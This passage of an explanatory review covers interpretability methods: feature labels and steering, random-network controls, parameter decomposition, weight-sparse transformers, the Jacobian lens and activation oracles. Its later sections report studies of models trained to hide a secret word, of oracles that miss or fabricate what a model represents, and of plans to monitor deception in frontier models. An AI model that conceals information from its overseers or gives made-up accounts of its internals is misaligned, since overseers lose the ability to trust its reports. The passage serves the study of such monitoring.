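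A label may also change with the dataset. Novels contain few advertisements, so a researcher who searched a library of fiction might find passages about farm vets and dying horses at the top of the results and call the feature "sick animals". In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem for neurons in the language model BERT and called it an interpretability illusion. A correct label can still fail on a new collection, since a feature for computer code has little to respond to in Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between two general collections of web text, where specialisation is a less likely explanation.

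Finally, a label may describe what triggers a feature without describing what the feature does. The veterinary feature might make the model more likely to output "appointment", help later layers identify the text as an advertisement, or do almost nothing. The same passages would activate it in all three cases.

### From triggers to effects

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with the feature once, at a typical strength, and seeing whether the output fits the label. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that this test is too narrow. They tried a range of strengths, steered with several features together, and compared the results with those from steering with random directions.

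One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it responded most strongly to statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model eight questions, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each at every strength.

| Amount of the feature added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

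For comparison, the vectors in the stream had an average length of about 1,600. At +500, the disclaimers disappeared and the model began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". If the feature simply produced disclaimers, adding more of it shouldn't make them disappear.

However, only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering, so damage to the text may account for part of the drop. Steering a feature with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B produced more fluent text. Weakening that feature cut disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent of answers, and all the answers switched to speaking as "we". The drop in disclaimers is what we would expect from the label, but the "we" is not. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen, they found no other switch to a second coherent style. But steering strong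 enough to change Qwen's style generally made its text incoherent too, so the screen can't show whether such switches are rare.

Steering with several features together also had an effect that their labels don't mention. Three of the Qwen features had labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder at the cosmos. When the researchers suppressed any one of them at −500, the model still answered a request for a soup recipe normally. When they suppressed all three, it offered a "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" with meaningless codes among the ingredients. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions disturbed the stream by the same amount and none of 360 when the researchers suppressed other sets of three features. These comparisons count against the obvious explanation that any large push breaks the model.

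Some effects are visible in the weights alone, without any texts. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) take the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token's embedding, which shows which tokens tend to switch the feature on. The dot product of its decoder vector with every token's output vector shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. For the veterinary feature, the first list might start with "puppy" and "vet", and the second with "appointment".

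About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models had a coherent list of output tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features had one in the first layers, but more than half did in the last. Coherent lists of input tokens were common in the early layers and disappeared after the first third of the model. The percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern across layers stayed much the same when they changed the cut-offs.

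They then removed features with coherent output lists and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, against 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features of the same size. Some of this difference is expected, because a vector that points along a token's output vector raises that token's score unless later layers cancel it.

Other features affect which parts of the text the next layer attends to from a given position. In the median case, removing the features that Liu and Deng had identified as having this role changed the position's attention at least 43 times as much as removing comparison features did. Such a feature might respond to veterinary advertisements without making any particular next word more likely, because it helps the model find the clinic's name earlier in the text. The method traces a feature's effects only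 to the output or the next layer, so it misses effects that develop over several layers.

Sometimes the best label for a feature would name an operation rather than a topic. Hoang and colleagues found that few features have the same effect in every context. They distinguish "value-like" features, which are tied to fixed information, from "pointer-like" features, which work on whatever the prompt contains. To identify value-like features, they moved the features for a city's country from one prompt to another, so that the model would place Paris in Japan without changing what it represents about the city's language. One of their tasks for pointer-like features used rules about invented words. The prompt states that every storpist is a stopin, and the model has to apply this rule to a new name.

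They found thousands of value-like features in each SAE but only 4 to 78 pointer-like ones per task, though they selected the two kinds too differently for a fair comparison of the counts. Removing a value-like feature often shifted the model's output along a few related directions. Removing a pointer-like feature mostly had scattered effects, as one would expect of features that help with copying. A labelling model that looks for a shared topic in the passages that activate a pointer-like feature may find none, or find one by accident.

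A feature's strong response to a concept doesn't guarantee a strong effect on the model's output either. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, gave GPT-2 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (the answer is "Mary"). Among SAE features that responded to one name much more than to others, the more selective ones tended to have less influence (a correlation of −0.56). With fifteen of these features removed together, the model still answered 98 percent of prompts correctly. When Munigety changed the wording of the prompts, the features still responded to the names, but their effects shrank considerably. This is one small model on one task, but it means a label could pass every test of what triggers a feature and still be a poor guide to changing the model.

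### One push, several concepts

Anyone who steers a model with a feature labelled "positive sentiment" presumably wants to change only sentiment. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether this is realistic. They generated about 380,000 sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then studied several kinds of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

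The features looked specific by the usual measures, with most predicting only one of the four properties. But each property was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

For each value, such as "positive", the researchers took the feature that tracked it best and set it to five times its highest normal activation. Probes on the model's last layer measured how much each value changed, and the researchers calculated

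selectivity = size of the change in the target / total size of the changes in the other properties' values

For example, if steering towards "positive" moves the reading for "positive" by 2, "past tense" by 1 and "science" by 3, the selectivity is 2/(1 + 3), or 0.5. The averages for different SAEs ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects added up to more than the intended effect. The measure is strict because the denominator adds up the changes in seven to nine other values. If steering moved every value equally, selectivity would be between 0.11 and 0.14, so steering did move the target more than it moved the other values on average.

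Mueller and colleagues found almost no interference between features. Steering with two features at once changed the readings by very nearly the sum of their separate effects. Each feature therefore has side effects of its own, and a developer who measures each feature's effects separately can predict what a combination will do. The overlap between kindness and beauty in Gemma's embeddings had similarly predictable side effects.

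The experiment used simple sentences and a strong push, and it measured changes in probe readings rather than in text the model wrote. The researchers also chose features by what those features detect. Earlier work by Arad and colleagues found that features chosen this way are almost never the ones that best control the output, which may explain part of the problem.

### Labels for a network that knows nothing

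Several of these studies compare features with random directions or with other features of the same size. Another important comparison is with features from an untrained network, which can also get convincing labels because the network's activations still depend on the input. An untrained model gives "puppy" the same random embedding every time, and traces of it remain in later layers. An SAE can learn a direction that responds to those traces, and the label "puppies" would then pass a detection test. The label would describe the feature correctly, but it would not be evidence that the model had learned anything about dogs.

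Méloux and colleagues compared such results to the dead salmon in the brain scanner, and they list examples from most branches of interpretability. Heat maps meant to show which parts of a picture matter to an image classifier can look just as sensible after someone randomises the classifier's weights. Probes recover grammar from random embeddings. Methods that match a network's internals to a proposed algorithm can find a match in a network that does not run that algorithm.

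Their remedy is to run the same analysis on the trained model and on a number of copies, B, with random weights. If k of the copies score at least as well as the trained model, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

is the usual statistical measure of how surprising the result would be if training made no difference. With 20 copies, none of which matches the trained model, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional limit of 0.05.

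When they applied this test to BERT with 100 random copies, some familiar findings weakened. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did far better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than on the random copies. BERT may well represent sentiment, but a probe can also score well by picking up traces of words like "awful". Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

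In a third test, the researchers examined a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. They kept Pythia-160M's trained embeddings and randomised the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates of places. A probe after the random layers accounted for about 38 percent, and probes on the trained model's last layers did clearly better than that. The later layers therefore add something to the map, but much of it is already in the embeddings.

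Other claims need different controls. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can do when the labels are unrelated to the activations. A random rotation tests whether individual coordinates are special, and the study of coordinate signs lacks this check. Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network a weak test.

### When several explanations fit

An explanation can pass all these tests even when other explanations fit equally well. Statisticians call a question identifiable if the data fit only one answer. The labels "pets" and "veterinary advertisements" were both possible until someone included the diary entry, and explanations of how a model works can be ambiguous in the same way.

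Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example that also applies to the vet's clinic. Suppose two neurons, A and B, are active in every veterinary advertisement, and the model writes "appointment" if either is active. One researcher removes B, sees that the model still writes "appointment", and concludes that A is responsible. Another removes A and concludes, for the same reason, that B is responsible. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

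The way out is a different experiment, which activates one neuron in a text that isn't an advertisement.

| Experiment | "A does it" predicts | "B does it" predicts | "Either is enough" predicts | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement, nothing changed | "appointment" | "appointment" | "appointment" | "appointment" |
| Other text, A activated | "appointment" | something else | "appointment" | "appointment" |
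| Other text, B activated | something else | "appointment" | "appointment" | "appointment" |

Only "either is enough" gets every row right. Real models also have this kind of redundancy, which may be one reason GPT-2 could lose fifteen name features and still name the right person. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

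Méloux and colleagues argue that even if a network implements one particular algorithm, researchers still need evidence that distinguishes it from other candidates. They ask researchers to state which explanations they considered, how well the best one fits, and how much it changes with the data or the random seed. If several fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. The deciding experiment was easy to identify in the example, but in a large model the backup route may be active only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will expose it.

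## Can the weights be taken apart, or trained to be readable?

Labels for neurons and features describe what a model represents as it processes a text, but not how it gets from one representation to the next. A perfect catalogue of activations might show that a feature for Paris is active in one layer and a feature for France a few layers later, but it would leave out the rule that connects them, which is in the parameters. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that understanding a model deeply requires studying the computations themselves, not just their inputs and outputs.

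Transcoders partly achieve this, but a transcoder is a different network from the feed-forward block it imitates, usually a much wider one, and it may produce the same outputs in a different way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a transcoder therefore doesn't show which of the model's parameters to edit to change a behaviour, and that it is a poor guide to what the model will do on text unlike the text researchers studied.

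Tracing the weights between known features is difficult too. In the toy network that stores three features in two dimensions, anything that reads the second feature's direction also picks up −0.5 from the first. In the weights, this looks like a connection between the two features, even if they never occur together and it has no effect. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls such connections interference weights, and notes that even a perfect list of features wouldn't remove them.

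### One matrix, two facts

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. Suppose a model turns capitals into countries by multiplying a vector by a matrix W. The vectors for Paris and Rome are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and those for France and Italy are (1, 1) and (1, −1). No single entry of W is about Paris, but W is the sum of two matrices that each hold one fact:

| | Top row | Bottom row | Output for Paris | Output for Rome |
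|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.4, 0.2 | −0.2, 1.4 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Paris component | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Rome component | 0.8, −0.6 | −0.8, 0.6 | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

Both components are rank-one matrices, so each reads a single direction and writes a single direction. There are many other ways to split W into two such matrices. For example, one matrix could hold W's left column and the other its right column, but then the model would need both to process Paris. In the split shown here, each capital needs only one component, so deleting the Rome component would not affect what the model does with Paris.

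*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training procedure with three requirements. The components must add up to the network's parameters, any one input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be as simple as possible. In the paper's example, a model might spread the fact that the sky is blue over many neurons in several layers, but the fact could still be a single component. Removing that component should not change the model's output on text where the colour of the sky is irrelevant.

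Their method used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered for a given input, kept the few that mattered most, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. It found the right components, with small errors, in three toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, including the toy model of superposition. But every component was as big as the whole network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the memory. The method also worked only within a narrow range of settings, including the number of components to keep for each input, and nobody knows the right number in advance for a real model.

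### Random cuts and hostile cuts

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, saved memory by splitting each matrix into rank-one pieces. They also trained a small predictor to give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input, and tested its predictions by weakening the pieces at random:

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, with each m_c drawn at random between g_c and 1

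Here v_c is the direction that piece c reads and u_c is the direction it writes. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 might stay, shrink or disappear. If the predictor gives a low importance to a piece that the model needs, the output goes wrong and training corrects the mistake. A penalty on high importances stops the predictor from giving every piece a high importance. This method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones, but Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey didn't try it on a language model.

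Random trials can miss the rare combination that does damage, so in 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the worst way to weaken the supposedly unimportant pieces. Suppose a decomposition stored the Paris fact twice, once for travel guides and once for history books, with a third piece to cancel the extra copy. The pieces would still add up to W, and each text would need only one of them. But if the adversary leaves both copies on and removes the third piece, the output for Paris is (2, 2) instead of (1, 1). The test therefore discourages the splitting common in SAEs.

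Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embedding table. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available pieces, with an average of 205 needed for each token. Many pieces have roles that are easy to describe. One responds to the word "it", and another to "and", "or" and "but". The method also works on attention, which transcoders and SAEs have handled poorly. In this model, one pair of pieces produced the behaviour of attending to the previous token in several heads at once, though researchers often attribute that behaviour to a single head.

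With all of its pieces switched on, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the pieces that the predictor marked as relevant to each token raised the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The protection against damaging combinations is also limited. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. A 20-step search for the worst combination produced a divergence of 0.83, and a 320-step search produced 40, enough to wreck the predictions. They argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can exploit harmless noise, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

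Giving the method up to eight times as many slots barely changed the number of pieces it used, whereas transcoders filled nearly all the slots they got. However, the pieces themselves can differ between runs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that across two decompositions of this model from different random seeds, the cosine similarity between a piece's directions and their closest match averaged only about 0.5. Parameter decomposition evidently shares SAEs' sensitivity to random seeds.

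### The princess's crown

A small circuit can be misleading. After "The princess lost", for example, the four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 59 percent. Six pieces alone produce the same prediction, but with a probability of 90 percent. Some of them carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the others respond to "lost" as a verb that a pronoun might follow. The six pieces also work when "lady" replaces "princess".

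But when the adversary partly restores the other pieces, the probability of "her" drops below 0.05 percent. The six pieces raise the probability of "her" but don't suppress the pathways that favour other words, and the full model must do both. When Bushnaq and colleagues included the adversary in the search for a circuit, the search kept 150 pieces, and they didn't attempt to explain them all.

They also tried editing the model by hand. They chose a piece that responds to the start of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and changed the direction it writes so that the model would finish emoticons with an "o", as a surprised face. The edit worked, but fine-tuning with LoRA on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. Bushnaq and colleagues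 say they picked an easy case.

Vigouroux and Sharkey got a more impressive result with a method that needs less compute because it decomposes only the parts of the weights that a chosen set of texts uses. Everything else goes into one large leftover component for each matrix. This component stays on for ordinary text, but the adversary can remove it on the chosen texts, so the small pieces have to reproduce the model's output there without it. For CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, this took about 7 percent of the compute of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model made of only these pieces still predicted CSS fairly well, but on English it tended to predict the word "the".

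They then applied the method to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the method found 248 pieces that the model uses for these two lines. When Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the output directions of pieces specific to each line, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions for most other text hardly changed. This is good evidence that the pieces reflect how the model works, because the decomposition wasn't trained to make such swaps possible. But short memorised phrases are probably much easier to edit than general knowledge. If a model stores a rule in two places, the method may also find only one of them.

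The researchers' announcement of the adversarial method, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". A commenter doubted that large transformers can be explained this way, because little in them seems to be sparse. The 12-layer model is only about as big as the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, so the results so far can't show whether parameter decomposition can explain large transformers.

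### Setting most weights to zero

Another option is to train a model whose weights are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model reads from and writes to just a few coordinates of the residual stream, so the model can't easily spread a concept over many coordinates. Sparsity also rules out most rotations of the axes, because they would make many of the zero weights nonzero.

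Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. Deleting a circuit from the full model badly hurt performance on the task.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron in an early layer is active for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

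Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing lists to predict when a model would make mistakes. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model writes two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which is enough, but the same two in 20 tokens give only 0.1. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list also made it close the list twice. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

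To link sparse models to ordinary ones more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They trained the pair so that predictions stayed good when a text passed through some layers of one model and then some of the other. A researcher can change a readable coordinate in the sparse model, translate the change, and apply it to the ordinary model. Changing the coordinate for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar edit meant to make the model end a line with a colon had a weaker effect.

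### How much of a sparse model is readable?

The circuits cover only a few chosen tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*) instead sampled single nonzero weights from the feed-forward blocks and tried to describe when each one matters. They removed a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule that picks out such places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and, in a separate run, only where it didn't.

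For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.0002, so the rule accounts for 80 percent of the effect. Restoring it only everywhere else reduces the rise to 0.0009, so those places account for 10 percent. The rule's score is the lower of 80 percent and 100 − 10 = 90 percent. Its score of 80 percent is above the pass mark of 75. A rule that applies to more than half of all tokens fails automatically.

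| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (ordinary) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Even in the ordinary models, about one weight in eight seemed to have a simple explanation until Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim checked the explanations on new text. The sparse models did far better on the stricter test, and about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed, but most nonzero weights still failed in every model. An explanation that passes also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

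The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated OpenAI's main results on small circuits and presented evidence that the circuits don't match the models' true computations. The princess example shows how this can happen: the six pieces that gave the right answer under gentle conditions failed under hostile ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the rest of a model at its average is an imperfect test and that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter one.

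### The price of readable models

At a fixed size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens the predictions. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of the same ability. This is partly because graphics chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models can never be as efficient as ordinary ones.

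With the same number of nonzero weights, a wider sparse model predicts better and has smaller circuits. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and a year later Barez and colleagues still listed both this and the cost as open problems.

The OpenAI researchers largely accept the objection that sparse models can't compete. One of them, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, writes of a "terrible cost" and calls the need to train new models a downside, which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. They would like to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and use them to learn which circuits to look for in frontier models. This will work only if sparse and ordinary models solve problems in similar ways. The mistake both make on long lists is some evidence that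 they do. Both also tend to do badly on the same tokens, but this is weaker evidence, because some tokens would be hard for any model to predict. GPT-3 also dates from 2020, so its circuits may not include the ones that matter most in current systems.

Their other proposal is to attach a sparse model to a frontier model and train it only on a narrow set of important texts, such as ones involving deception or refusal. That would take much less work than explaining everything the frontier model does. But so far they have tried bridges only on a four-layer model, in tasks involving quotation marks and colons. Deception may not have a circuit small enough to fit on a page.

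Milder constraints may reduce performance less. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons can be active at once rather than how many weights are nonzero. Most of the neurons then respond to one thing, and making the model moderately wider can make up for the lost performance. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that among models trained to be interpretable, larger ones separate human concepts more cleanly. If this holds for frontier models, developers wouldn't have to choose between size and readability, although they might still have to spend more to reach a given level of ability.

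Developers also have less reason to train models with sparse weights if researchers can trace circuits through the neurons of ordinary models, as Arora and colleagues did. A sparse model would still have far fewer connections between neurons to follow.

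## Can activations be translated into sentences?

Tracing a circuit can show how a model gets from one internal state to the next, but each example takes a lot of work. Someone who only wants to know what the model represents at a particular word might instead translate the activation there into plain English. A tool that could translate a whole activation would remove the need to search for directions and label them one at a time. Several recent methods attempt this, with output ranging from a list of words to a few short paragraphs.

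### Reading an activation as words

The simplest approach is the logit lens, a method from 2020. It uses a vector from an earlier layer, instead of the final one, to score each token in the model's vocabulary as a possible next token. This works well near the end of a model and worse in earlier layers, because later layers change how the model represents things.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes those layers into account. Anthropic researchers introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In effect, they nudge an activation slightly and measure how the model's final vector moves, both at the same position and at every later one. A small enough nudge has a proportional effect, so a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, describes it. They average these matrices over a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer:

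J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector at position t′. To read an activation, the lens computes

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm is the usual rescaling step and W_U holds the output vectors of all the tokens. This gives every token a score, and researchers look at the top of the list.

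The averaging separates what an activation represents from how the model uses it in one prompt. Suppose the model is asked whether an animal would make a good pet, and adding some pet-ness to the activation raises the score of "pet" by 3 and the score of "yes" by 4. When the model is asked whether the animal is wild, the same change raises "pet" by 1 and lowers "yes" by 4. The average effect is 2 for "pet" and 0 for "yes", so the lens lists only "pet".

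The words read from the activations can reveal steps that never appear in the text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activation's strengths along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

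Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers did, which suggests that the model works out the animal first, and that the animal swap didn't work simply because the "spider" vector contains some "8". Similarly, when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list in successively later layers.

### A small share of the activity

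Each token has its own J-lens vector at each layer, and there are more tokens than dimensions, so a long enough combination of these vectors could probably match any activation. The researchers therefore combine only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and don't allow negative strengths. The J-space is their name for the set of activations that these combinations can produce. The part of an activation in the J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance.

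That small part has a large effect on what the model says about its own state. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They built vectors for different items without using the lens and split each vector into its J-space part and the rest. Swapping only the J-space parts of two items put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials across 14 categories. Swapping the rest, which carried about 93 percent of the variance, did so in 5 percent. This difference is partly a result of the method, since the lens picks out directions by their effect on later words.

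Ablation gives more independent evidence that the J-space matters. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a passage, and judging sentiment and grammar. Its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero under the heaviest ablation. Its scores on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets also fell, to well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations.

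The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain has a limited workspace that many separate processes can read. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences, but it reports that ablating part of the J-space made models describe experiences, including those of an imagined person opening a letter, in a flatter, more mechanical style.

Much of the information in a model never passes through the J-space, or passes through it without being used. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the vectors for "Spanish" and "French". The model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

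Line length, which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents on a curve, is a more worrying case for anyone relying on the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 was only asked to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and it answered 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65. A concept's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

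The lens also has no single vector for a concept that takes several tokens to write, although extensions can handle some phrases. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise. Either these layers hold little that the model could put into words, or the lens can't read them.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions in a text give very noisy slopes, which distort the average. Their method sorts the activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and learns how much weight to give each cluster. In practice, this mostly means discarding the bad clusters. In preliminary tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

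Some of the J-lens's omissions may result from its design. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that the lens favours features that change slowly and affect the output, so it could easily miss a feature that is used briefly for internal bookkeeping and then disappears.

### Asking an oracle

A list of words is a clumsy way to express a thought such as "the user is probably a doctor pretending to be a patient". An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in ordinary sentences. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small LoRA correction to its weights. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, the method adds the activation h to the oracle's own vector r, after scaling it to the same length:

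r̃ = r + ‖r‖ h/‖h‖

The oracle trains on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about hidden instructions, some are yes-or-no questions, and in others the oracle has to supply the text around the activation.

An oracle's answers depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by 10 percent. One rewording replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern. Oracles can also give false answers. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one made up an explanation about users choosing a memorable code. These oracles had a narrow training set, so better ones may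 be more reliable.

Oracles would be more useful if they indicated which of their answers were guesses. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares several ways to measure an oracle's confidence, using models trained to give hints about a secret word but never to write it. There were 20 possible words, and each oracle answered 6,000 questions. One method prompts the oracle for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Another samples twenty answers and counts how many agree. A third scores each of the 20 words directly instead of letting the oracle write freely.

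The last three columns of the table give the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is useless.

| Model | Correct in free text | Correct when choosing from 20 words | Stated number | Agreement | Choice from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
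| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

An oracle's stated confidence does not help show whether its answer is right. The Gemma-2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time. In one example, the Qwen3.6 oracle gave 100 percent confidence both to the right answer, "blue", and to a wrong one. Its repeated samples were more informative, since 75 percent agreed with the right answer and 10 percent with the wrong one.

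The oracles also had more information than their free-text answers showed. Most of the wrong answers named none of the 20 candidates and were generic words such as "secret" or "password". On those same questions, the oracles picked the right word a third to half of the time when Torrielli and colleagues made them choose from the candidates. But an investigator who doesn't know what a model is hiding has no list of candidates, so agreement between samples is the more practical check.

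Training an oracle on the model it will examine can make the oracle less accurate. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide words such as "leaf" or "moon" while giving clues, then trained oracles on those models' activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word did so 71 percent of the time, and those trained on a model hiding the same word only 35 percent.

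A simple probe could still read the missing word from the oracle's own activations. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore "leaf" because it was present in every training activation and was almost never the answer. The differences between oracles were much smaller for models that had learned to refuse all questions about the word, because every oracle did poorly on those models.

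### From a vector to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads this text and tries to produce the original activation. It has only the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, followed by a learned linear step. Training reduces

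L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where z is the verbalizer's text for the activation h and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. This is an SAE's reconstruction error, with English in place of a list of feature strengths.

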